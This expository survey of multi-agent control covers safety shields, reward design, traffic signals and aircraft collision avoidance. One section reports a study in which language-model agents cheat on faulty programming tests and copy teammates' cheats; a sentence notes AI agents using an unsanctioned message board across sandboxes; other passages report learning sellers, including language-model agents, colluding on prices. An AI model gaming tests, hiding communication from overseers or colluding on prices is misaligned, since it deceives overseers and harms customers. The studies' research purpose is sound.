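Brorholt and colleagues use promises to build local shields for a platoon of ten cars. The front car changes speed at random, and each of the other nine has a controller that observes the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once a second, the controller chooses to brake at 2 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s² or hold the current speed. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If two cars touch, both stop and no longer respond to their controllers.

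Suppose each controller only has to keep the gap ahead within these limits. Then a shield exists only for the car at the back. Any other car might be hit from behind, and a damaged car can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. Letting the controller observe the gap behind would not help, because a car cannot stop another from driving into it.

In a line of cars, a shield can rely on the car behind to brake. The last car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee the gap ahead without any assumption. The next car's shield is computed assuming this guarantee, which rules out a collision from behind. Its own guarantee then supports the third car's shield, and so on to the front. Each agent relies only on agents earlier in this order, as in the chain rule for contracts. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if every agent has a local shield under these assumptions, the shields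 together enforce the property for the whole system, with no communication while the agents run.

Local shields took much less time to compute than a central one. After 12 hours, a central shield for three cars was less than 3 per cent complete, which suggests it would take more than two weeks in total. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local ones took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controllers could use it because their situations are alike.

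The order also limits the damage from a broken promise. Suppose the fifth car from the back loses its shield and drives into the car ahead. The four cars behind it keep their guarantees, because their shields allow for anything it can do within the model, but the cars further forward lose theirs. A wrong model is more serious, since all the shields rely on it. For example, the proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 2 m/s², which is gentle for a real car.

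Someone also has to find promises that work, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. In their second example, ten chemical production units pass material to each other and to two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run empty. One of these two units cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier delivers too little to meet maximum demand. The researchers therefore required every unit to avoid running empty, a stricter property than the original. With these promises, computing the local shields took less than a second.

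### Learning behind the shields

Shields can also make local models more accurate. Without them, a car in a platoon might be hit from behind, so its future depends on the cars behind it as well as those ahead. Once the shields rule out collisions, each car depends only on the traffic ahead. Brorholt and colleagues use this one-way dependence in cascading learning, which trains the agents one at a time, starting with those that depend on no other controller. In the platoon, training starts with the car just behind the front one and moves backwards.

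Each controller then learns alongside the finished versions of all the controllers that affect it. Brorholt and colleagues prove that its observations have the same probabilities during training as in the final system. This avoids the problem of the junction whose local model became outdated when its neighbour re-optimised. But the method works only if influence runs in one direction. If two junctions affect each other, no training order lets each controller learn after the other is finished.

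The score in the platoon experiment was the sum of all nine gaps over 100 seconds, so lower was better as long as the cars were safe. Cascading learning scored 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres. Shielded cars that acted at random averaged about 80 metres. A single shielded controller for the whole platoon did only slightly better, probably because it had so many joint states and actions to learn about.

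For the cars, MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, achieved the lowest cost without a shield. Its best run had a cost of 16,854 and an average gap of at most 19 metres, with cars driving very close together and risking a crash. In other runs, penalties for unsafe states often pushed the cost above 100,000. In the chemical plant, cascading learning had the lowest cost, 172, compared with 292 for a central shielded controller and 291 for MAPPO without a shield.

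Cascading learning does not guarantee the team optimum, since each agent minimises only its own cost. If every agent finds its unique best policy, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that any change would make at least one agent worse off. This is a weak guarantee about welfare. Suppose that braking often lowers the cost of the car behind the front car by 1 metre but raises the cost of each of the eight cars behind it by 10 metres. Braking less often would lower the platoon's total cost by 79 metres, but the outcome with frequent braking is still Pareto optimal because the change would raise that car's own cost by 1 metre.

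### Promises that support each other

A grid of junctions has no natural order, so Adalat and colleagues certify a set of temporal obligations all at once. Each obligation is a rule about what an agent must always do, must do next, or must do until some event occurs. Together, the obligations must imply the safety property of the whole system.

For each obligation, the method builds an automaton that detects when the agent has broken it beyond repair. It then combines these automata with a model of the environment and searches for states in which all the promises can continue to hold. The search goes as follows:

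1. Start with every combined state.
2. Remove a state if some agent has already broken its promise there. Also remove it if there is no way to give each agent at least one permitted action so that every combination of permitted actions leads only to states still in the set.
3. Repeat until nothing more can be removed.

The result is the greatest fixed point, the largest set of states that passes this test. If this set contains the starting state, the contract is certified, and the lists of permitted actions become the agents' shields.

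The agents can rely on each other in a circle because the proof uses induction over time, as it did for the junctions' queues. But this certificate doesn't order the agents in a way that would limit how far a failure spreads, so if one agent acts outside its list, the theorem no longer covers any of them. The theorem also requires a finite model that includes every transition relevant to the promises, and each agent must be able to determine its own list from what it observes.

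In Pressure Plate, one of the test environments, a runner has to pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door stays open only while a teammate stands on a plate, and the runner must always have a way back until the team reaches the goal. A cautious shield has to allow for teammates who walk away, so it keeps the runner out of the doors. This is safe, but the runner can never reach the goal. In the certified contract, the teammates promise to stay on their plates until the team reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

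In another environment, Connector, one agent has to keep a reserved route clear, but a teammate can enter it. The agent cannot force the teammate to leave, so no independent shield can guarantee a clear route. A contract can instead require the teammate to stay off the route.

Certification happens before training. In the largest search, the algorithm considered 12,001 sets of obligations for a car platoon and certified 22. In a food-collection task, it certified 390 of 4,097. The search for Pressure Plate considered only two sets, so its result is weak evidence that useful obligations are easy to find automatically.

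Certification also brings back the problem of joint states, because the combined model includes all the agents. Adalat and colleagues' platoon has three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps below 20, whereas the ordered method handled ten cars with gaps of up to 200 metres. Letting promises depend on each other therefore requires more computation.

### Choosing among safe contracts

Adalat and colleagues select among the certified contracts during training by having the agents try one for a block of five or ten episodes, recording the team's reward and then choosing the next. They favour contracts with high recent rewards and, in most of the environments, those with little recent data. They give older results less weight because the agents' policies are still improving.

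All agents must switch contracts at the same time, between episodes, because a mixture of two safe contracts can be unsafe. In the two-action example, agent 2 could promise to choose 0 under one contract, and agent 1 could promise this under another. If agent 2 moves to the second contract while agent 1 is still using the first, neither is bound to choose 0, so both may choose 1.

If some certified contract permits an optimal safe policy, the best policy available under the certified contracts is also optimal. Training may still fail to find that contract or policy, and Adalat and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for the selection method. A contract that prescribes the best action in every state would permit an optimal safe policy, but the designer would already have to know the solution to write it.

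The experiments compared 15 algorithmic variants across six environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. In three environments, including Pressure Plate and Connector, the chosen safety property allowed no independent shields. Where ordinary local shields were available, contracts raised the reward close to that of a central controller with a central shield. Training with contracts took about as long as with ordinary local shields, not counting the time to build the library. These runs are evidence about reward in small tasks, but three runs without a violation would add little to the safety claim, which depends on the proof and its conditions.

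### Contracts that allow for failure

These shields rely on promises that agents can keep with certainty, but a robot whose wheels sometimes slip may be unable to make such a promise. Klukas and Neary's contracts allow for such failures by setting time limits and required success probabilities. They also require agents to get something done, so a team that stands still does not satisfy them.

But this method does not block dangerous actions. In the chess-piece environment, a robot that enters lava can no longer act, and this counts as one way to fail the contract. A designer who needs to rule out such events would have to add a shield.

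Each contract applies to a subtask rather than a particular robot, and the training algorithm searches for a robot that can satisfy it. In one run, each attempted move had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. The king managed to press its assigned yellow plate in only about 1 per cent of test runs and reached the throne by that route in 55 per cent. After about 0.94 million training steps, the algorithm switched to another route, and it later gave two of the king's new subtasks to the knight. By 2.75 million steps, every subtask on the chosen route had an estimated success rate of at least 98 per cent.

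The contracts combine only if idle robots do not interfere with the one that is working. If an idle robot drifts into a doorway, the other robots' success probabilities may no longer be correct. Only one subtask runs at a time, so two independent subtasks of ten steps each take 20 steps instead of ten.

The perfect scores on the three benchmarks come from 50 final tests per training run, or 250 for each benchmark. Even if we treat these as independent samples from one process, 250 successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 1.2 per cent.

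The evidence that the policies satisfy their contracts is weaker. The algorithm estimates each policy's probability of success from 128 test runs that start in randomly chosen states, but the contract requires the probability to hold from the worst possible starting state. Suppose a policy always succeeds from 99 of 100 starting states and always fails from the last. Its average success rate is 99 per cent, but the highest probability it can guarantee is zero. Klukas and Neary say that their estimates are not certified bounds on the worst case. Their proof of the composition result assumes that the policies satisfy their contracts, which the experiments do not establish.

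The figure of 7 to 11 times more training time for the comparison methods comes from separate short trials, with three runs per setting. In one benchmark, the median time was 1.1 seconds for the contract method and between 10.2 and 10.8 seconds for the others. The contract method stored its policies in tables, while the others trained neural networks, so the trials cannot show how much of the difference is due to contracts. The trials also timed a limited amount of training, not how long each method needed to reach a given success rate.

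An engineer can replace a broken robot with any robot that satisfies the same contract, without retraining the rest of the team. This works only if the replacement can succeed from every state in which the previous subtask might end, including states the original robot rarely encountered.

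## Simulation experiments: what independent learners do in a shared system

When no theorem covers a system's welfare, researchers can simulate all the controllers together and measure the result. They can also change only one thing, such as the reward, to help identify the cause of a failure.

### Three rewards for the same agents

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, adapted a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur about a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded. In their version, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with x agents adds

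x e^(−x/6)

to welfare. This is highest, at about 2.2, when six agents come. There are far too many agents to have six on every night, so the best arrangement has six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Welfare is then 13.24.

Each agent keeps an estimate of its reward for each night and updates the estimate for the night it just attended. It is more likely to choose nights with high estimates, and it explores less as time passes. Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards using the same learning settings. In typical results after 2,000 weeks, average welfare was 13.05 when each agent received its difference reward with absence as the default, 6.01 when every agent received the welfare of the whole week, and 3.25 when the agents on each night split that night's welfare equally.

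The equal-split reward produced a tragedy of the commons, in which agents who each pursue their own gain leave everyone worse off. An agent's share on a night with x agents is e^(−x/6). In the best arrangement, each of the 132 agents on the crowded night gets almost nothing, and any one of them could get 0.31 by joining a night with six others. Those six would lose a total of 0.34, so the move would lower welfare by about 0.03. The other agents have the same incentive, so they keep moving until every night has 24 agents and welfare is 3.08. This game has a potential function, and the agents learned to play close to its equilibrium, so the low welfare came from the reward rather than a failure to learn.

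With the difference reward, the same agent would get −0.03 for joining the six and almost exactly 0 for staying, so it stays. The best arrangement is therefore an equilibrium.

The optimum is also an equilibrium when all agents receive total welfare as their reward, but these agents took about 6,500 weeks to reach it, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. The figure of 6.01 comes from agents that were still learning. They learned slowly because 167 other agents also affect the total, which makes it hard for each agent to tell how its own choice changed its reward (the credit assignment problem). By the measure Wolpert and colleagues use, the effect of an agent's own choice is about 11 times clearer in the difference reward. To calculate that reward, an agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night.

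In a variant where only one night counted, rewarding agents with total welfare worked well in small groups but worse as the number of agents grew. Group size hardly affected the performance of the difference reward. A designer who tested only a small group could have missed the problem with total welfare.

Calculating the difference reward week by week, as these experiments did, can mislead agents whose actions change a later state. At the bar, however, one week's attendance affects the next only through what the agents learn. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer acknowledge in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the version of their theory behind these experiments does not guarantee optimal welfare in every system, but the experiments show that it worked well enough in this one.

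### How much of the neighbours' reward to include

At the bar, any agent could crowd any other, but in a power grid the strongest effects are often between neighbours. *Distributed Value Functions* (Schneider, Wong and colleagues, 1999) proposed a method for such networks in which each node observes, acts and earns rewards locally. Each node also receives its neighbours' current estimates of their own long-run value, and learns to estimate a weighted sum of future rewards across the network. A neighbour's estimate includes information from nodes further away, so no node has to communicate with the whole grid.

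*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) reports that agents that considered only their own rewards could learn policies that failed to maximise the total reward, and that adding their neighbours' rewards improved performance. The survey also describes a 2009 traffic simulation in which each junction learned which of its actions would suit its neighbours. Results improved substantially when junctions gave some weight to what suited their neighbours.

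Later work made the weight adjustable. In *PowerNet* (2020), agent i's reward is

Σⱼ α(dᵢⱼ) rⱼ,

where dᵢⱼ is its distance from agent j. If α is 0 for all other agents, the reward is purely local, and if α is 1 for everyone, it is the total. The bar experiments suggest why a setting between these extremes may work best. If influence fades with distance, leaving out distant rewards removes much of the noise and little of the information about the agent's own effect.

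The choice of reward also matters in recent energy studies. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each power line an agent that observes only that line, with another learning agent above them. It warns that a global reward can make learning unstable, so it adds intermediate rewards. For distributed voltage control, Liu et al. (2026) report that the reward weights and the strength of coordination between controllers were critical to performance, while the discount factor mattered less. A good result with one set of weights therefore may not hold with another.

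### Traffic signals with and without coordination

Traffic signals should keep journeys short, but it is hard to train a junction's controller directly on travel time. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025) explains that a controller cannot observe the network's average travel time when it chooses a phase, and that this average is hard to attribute to a single choice. Researchers therefore train controllers on substitutes such as queue length and measure travel time afterwards. This final measurement is essential because a controller can do well on its substitute while the network does badly.

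*Learning Scalable Multi-Agent Coordination by Spatial Differentiation for Traffic Signal Control* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulated networks of 6 to 48 junctions. Each junction's basic reward depended on the number of cars waiting there. After ten seconds, the method corrected this reward based on whether traffic at neighbouring junctions had got worse. It produced far shorter average travel times than independent learners without the correction.

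However, the independent learners converged more reliably than QMIX, which trains all the junctions through one joint value function. Liu and colleagues suspect that the joint problem had too many dimensions. They also sketch a proof that their own method converges to a Nash equilibrium. They argue that each junction's transition probabilities stay fixed once the reward includes the neighbours, but those probabilities still depend on the neighbours' policies, which keep changing during learning. The proof therefore has a gap, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

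*CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested larger networks, including a 196-junction network based on New York. Each junction's controller uses traffic data from neighbouring junctions as well as its own. Its reward falls as queues grow on the roads leading into its junction and on those leading out, which lead into neighbouring junctions. During training, its estimates of long-run value also take its neighbours' actions into account.

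The table gives average travel times in seconds for New York. MaxPressure is a fixed rule for balancing traffic between the roads into and out of each junction. In CoLight, each junction's controller learns how much weight to give to traffic at neighbouring junctions, and in SocialLight it estimates its own contribution to traffic in its neighbourhood.

| Method | Lower demand | Higher demand |
|---|---|---|
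| Fixed timings | 1,507 | 1,660 |
| MaxPressure | 1,180 | 1,536 |
| CoLight | 1,222 | 1,476 |
| SocialLight | 772 | 1,107 |
| CoordLight | 748 | 1,039 |

CoordLight halved travel time at the lower demand compared with fixed timings. But learned coordination did not always help. CoLight produced longer travel times than the simple MaxPressure rule at the lower demand in New York and in two of the three tests on a network from Jinan. By contrast, Liu and colleagues had found that learned methods clearly beat MaxPressure, so the ranking seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

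The table does not include a plain independent learner, but CoordLight compares its full system with a simpler, independent version on a network of 16 junctions with heavy traffic. The full system had shorter queues and travel times. However, the simpler version also lacked the neural network's memory and attention components, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from coordination. In a more precise test, removing only the part that uses neighbours' actions during training made learning slower and less stable.

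Replacing CoordLight's detailed description of each road with a simple vehicle count significantly reduced performance. Some of its improvement over earlier methods may therefore also come from a better model of each junction's own traffic.

*Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) argues that signal control is a problem for a single agent and that dividing it among several adds needless complexity. This may be true of a small region, but with eight phases per junction, 196 junctions have about 10¹⁷⁷ joint actions, far too many for a central controller to compare one by one.

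Simulations also test only the disturbances that researchers include. Zhang and colleagues added random errors to the measured position of the first moving car on each road. When these errors had a standard deviation of 30 metres, average travel time rose by little more than 2 per cent. They left accidents and road closures for future work. They also trained each policy for the same network and level of demand on which they tested it, so the results do not show how it would perform in a different city.

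### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Better coordination between agents usually helped the whole system in the traffic experiments, but between competing sellers it can harm customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that each used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. A seller's state was all the prices from the previous period, and its reward was its own profit. The sellers could communicate only through their prices.

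Two such sellers typically earned profits 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

A small example shows why this response keeps prices up. Suppose each seller earns 10 per period at high prices. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 once, but then both earn 6 for three periods before prices recover. The immediate gain is 5. At γ = 0.95, the later loss is

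4 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) ≈ 10.8,

so undercutting does not pay. At γ = 0.5, the loss is only 3.5 and undercutting does pay. In the simulations, too, prices were lower when the sellers gave less weight to future profits.

One criticism is that the sellers needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. At one price change per hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years. Sellers could train in a simulator first, but *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) found that high prices consistently broke down when trained sellers competed outside the setting in which they had learned. The sellers had adapted too closely to their training partners. Restricting the strategies they could learn made the high prices more robust.

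The learning rule also affects prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared sellers that learned only from the prices they charged with sellers that also worked out what other prices would have earned. The first kind could end up with prices well above the competitive level, while the second priced much more competitively. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents based on language models also reached high prices, without the long training that Q-learning requires. These experiments show that independent agents can learn to keep prices high, but they don't measure how often pricing software does so in real markets.

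### Tested alone, used in company

Some agents behave well when researchers test them alone but not when they work with others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructed them not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault.

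Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams, with a shared record of their teammates' programs and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of these, 94 per cent of those that saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's cheat explains only part of the difference between 7 and 94 per cent. The team instructions also said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. In a later experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. With the model used in most of the experiments, 44 per cent of agents cheated when there were none and 96 per cent when there was one. With an older model, GPT-4.1, the figures were 9 and 86 per cent.

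To find out why a cheat spread, Vaid also changed its label and kept the cheat itself the same. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record listed the acceptance as reversed by an audit. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated. Acceptance therefore explains part of the effect. Agents probably also cheated because they learned from the record how to pass the test.

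These agents are language models with fixed weights, not MDP controllers, so the percentages do not apply to traffic signals or batteries. The experiments also used only one kind of task, and in most of them the first cheat was planted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, but for the other models, testing one agent alone would have poorly predicted how it behaved in a team. A controller that passes a test alone may likewise behave differently once other controllers change what it observes.

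Testing the agents together is better, but finding no failure in a simulation doesn't rule out failure under other conditions. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions were honest. A designer who had tested only the second problem could easily have concluded that cheating does not spread in such networks.

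## Observation of deployed systems: collision avoidance, pricing, trading and traffic

Regulators have approved at least one controller computed from a local MDP, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which advises pilots to change or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It is the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control, and mostly acts in the final minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the design and testing of ACAS X and its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose rules engineers wrote by hand.

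### The model of an encounter

The MDP for vertical manoeuvres has five state variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the two aircraft are too close horizontally. Its actions are to give no advisory or to give one of the possible advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". A collision carries a very large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one to discourage needless alerts.

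In the model, the other aircraft, called the intruder, accelerates at random, upwards as often as downwards. The model does not include the possibility that the intruder's pilot is also following advice. The pilot who receives the advisory responds after a random delay.

Dynamic programming solves the MDP backwards from the moment of possible collision. One step earlier, the expected cost of each advisory is the cost of issuing it plus the average cost of the states it could lead to. The algorithm stores these costs in a table and moves back another step. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that computing the table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second, averages the stored costs over the states that fit its sensor readings, and picks the action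 with the lowest average cost.

The resulting policy surprised some engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the policy is often to wait, because a few more seconds may show which aircraft will end up higher.

### When both aircraft have the system

Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Its pilot takes five seconds to respond, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. About 10.6 seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is 100 feet higher. If the other aircraft has stayed level, this is just enough to avoid a near mid-air collision, which the industry defines as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

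If the intruder's system also advises a climb, both aircraft rise together and the gap stays at zero. If it advises a descent, the gap reaches 100 feet after only 8.6 seconds. Two copies of a good local policy can therefore do better or worse than one, depending on whether they choose opposite directions. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that sensor errors could lead both systems to advise a climb, and that the developers of TCAS concluded the systems needed an explicit way to coordinate.

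ACAS X uses the same coordination protocol as TCAS. Every aircraft has a fixed address, and the system on the aircraft with the lower address chooses first and sends the other a message, either "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend". The other aircraft's system then adds a large penalty to every action that the message rules out. According to Katz and colleagues, choosing the best joint action centrally would give better results, but the protocol is simpler and needs less communication. As with the shields for a platoon of cars, the fixed order lets one agent rely on another's commitment.

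The protocol is simple because opposite vertical directions are always compatible. Turns are harder to coordinate. Two aircraft that meet head-on should turn in the same direction, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best choice is less clear. ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, therefore selects its turn messages from a second table computed from another MDP.

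With several intruders, ACAS X calculates each action's expected penalty against each intruder separately, then picks the action whose highest penalty is lowest. If climbing has expected penalties of 1 against one intruder and 9 against another, while descending has 4 and 5, the system advises a descent because its highest penalty is 5 rather than 9. But each penalty comes from a model with only one intruder, so a proof about pairs of aircraft would not automatically cover three.

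Coordinated advisories do not guarantee that pilots will comply. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. The systems advised one pilot to climb and the other to descend, but the first pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that reversing the second pilot's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS logic did not allow it. Pilots' procedures now give TCAS advisories priority over a controller's instructions.

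### Evidence from simulations and flights

Near mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to evaluate a collision avoidance system from recorded cases alone. Before the development of ACAS X, researchers used nine months of US radar data to build statistical models of how aircraft behave when close together. Engineers draw artificial encounters from these models and simulate each one with and without the system. In simulations of this kind, TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both pilots respond.

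In an early comparison on identical simulated encounters, ACAS X had a 47 per cent lower collision risk than TCAS and issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. However, it issued 38 per cent more advisories during approaches to parallel runways, a situation its designers had not explicitly modelled.

Very rare failures are also hard to find with random simulation. If a near collision has a probability of one in a billion, engineers need billions of runs to estimate that probability. They can instead sample dangerous encounters more often and correct the estimate for the oversampling, or use reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) did with prototypes of ACAS X. These searches can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain.

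The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters, always at safe distances, to check their simulators and gather pilots' opinions. A nine-month evaluation on ordinary flights then showed that the tracking and the traffic warnings needed adjustment. Monitoring of TCAS in service has also helped to measure false alarms. In some situations, more than 80 per cent of its alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

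Between 1970 and 2025, the number of hours flown by passenger and cargo jets grew eightfold, while their rate of mid-air collisions fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS is widely considered an important contributor. But radar, air traffic control and training also improved during this period, so the accident record cannot show how much of the fall was due to TCAS. It also provides little evidence about MDP-based control, because the system in use was TCAS, which is not based on an MDP.

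Even decades of flying with ACAS X might not show whether it reduces collisions. Jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so at the current rate we would expect a collision roughly every nine years. Over 20 years, that would mean about two collisions, or one if ACAS X halved the rate, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### What the proofs cover

Engineers can prove some things about events too rare to measure. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) could not verify the whole system directly because its table is so large, so they derived a safe region for each advisory. Following the advisory from any position and speed in that region cannot lead to a near collision.

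*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) states a later version of the resulting theorem, in which no collision occurs if an encounter starts in a safe region and the system issues a new advisory only when the aircraft are in that advisory's safe region. As in the proof about queues at nine junctions, each step preserves the condition that makes the next step safe.

The theorem applies to ACAS X only where the table's advice meets this condition, so Jeannin and colleagues checked all 649 billion points on the table's grid. Assuming that pilots respond after three seconds, they found about 15 billion points, or 2.3 per cent, where the advice did not meet the condition even though a safe alternative existed. The other 97.7 per cent include points where no available advisory met the condition, so not all of them were safe.

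In one of the failures, an aircraft was climbing and would have passed the intruder's altitude in time. The table's recommendation, "do not climb", kept the aircraft in the intruder's path and led to a near collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the designers began to improve.

Many of the failures were less serious than they first appeared. The proof assumed that a pilot follows one advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild one and strengthens it later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for a follow-up advisory, and the number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply pilots were assumed to respond. Some of these may also be harmless, since the test is sufficient for safety but not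 necessary.

Neither analysis covers encounters in which both aircraft use the system. Both assume that the intruder flies in a straight line, and both leave out the extra costs through which ACAS X enforces coordination messages. They check only the points on the grid, although the system interpolates between them in flight. An earlier proof about TCAS considered two equipped aircraft, but Jeannin and colleagues note that it assumed, rather than proved, that one would receive advice to climb and the other to descend.

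In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) drop the assumption of a straight path and treat the intruder as a second player who can change its vertical speed and, in one model, its direction. They prove that, under stated conditions, the first aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within its limits. Kazemi and colleagues used the same worst-case reasoning to train controllers against an opponent.

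The proof covers an intruder with its own avoidance system, without modelling that system, if the intruder's movements stay within the limits. The limits are needed because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. The theorem proves only that a safe manoeuvre exists. Showing that the ACAS X table recommends it would require another comparison like the one by Jeannin and colleagues.

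### Why aircraft are a favourable case

These proofs are feasible because most encounters involve only two aircraft, so a few variables can describe the joint state. Encounters also last about a minute, which limits how far a modelling error can spread. In the bound by Suau and colleagues, for example, the damage from an outdated local model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps remaining.

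The aircraft also share a protocol. Standards bodies publish a single description of the algorithms for all manufacturers, most recently in documents announced by EUROCAE (2023), so an engineer can know how another manufacturer's unit will respond to a message. A road network has no equivalent if each city buys its signal controllers from a different company and none of them publishes its algorithm. Engineers must also know every channel between the agents, since a proof that assumes independence fails if there is an unlisted one. Greenblatt reports an example in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), where about 1,200 AI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

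The shared protocol also allows ACAS X to replace TCAS gradually. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Since March 2025, European rules have allowed larger passenger aircraft to carry either ACAS Xa or the older TCAS version 7.1 logic, according to FlightGlobal. EUROCONTROL's guide to these systems describes further variants that were not yet approved for European airspace when it was published. ACAS X will have to work alongside TCAS for years, so any guarantee about an encounter between the two also depends on rules that were not derived from an MDP.

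### Pricing software at fuel stations

Competing fuel stations have no single designer or agreed protocol, and it is not publicly known whether their pricing software uses an MDP. The same is true of the trading algorithms in the 2010 flash crash. These cases can show what happens when automated controllers react to each other, but they do not test the theorems.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price data but no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour that would suggest adoption. They found that most of these changes happened around 2017.

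Comparing stations that use the software with stations that don't could mislead, because stations that expect higher margins may be more likely to buy it. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations. This removes much of the bias, because a headquarters probably does not base its decision on conditions at one station. The estimate would still be wrong if headquarters that bought the software also made other changes that raised margins.

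Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues found that in areas with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose 28 per cent when both did. For a station earning 8 cents per litre, that would add about 2 cents.

Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern. Software that predicted demand more accurately should also have helped stations without competitors and stations whose rival had not adopted it. The results are consistent with the software weakening competition, as happened among the simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues. But the researchers observed prices, not the algorithms, so they could not tell whether the software had learned to punish price cuts.

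The stations may also have coordinated through a common supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the possibility that a software company acts as a hub for its customers. Regulators would need to respond differently in that case, because separate algorithms that learn to keep prices high have no common supplier to investigate. From the evidence, Clark and Ershov conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition".

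### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash, and their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) traced it to one large sale. According to Daly's *The Telltale Trade*, a trader at the asset manager Waddell & Reed tried to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index in 20 minutes. The algorithm that carried out the sale set its pace by the market's trading volume.

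High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them. The price of the futures fell by about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44 pm. The high-frequency traders then passed contracts rapidly among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report, which calls this a "hot potato" effect. According to *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a reposted press account, they traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 net. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

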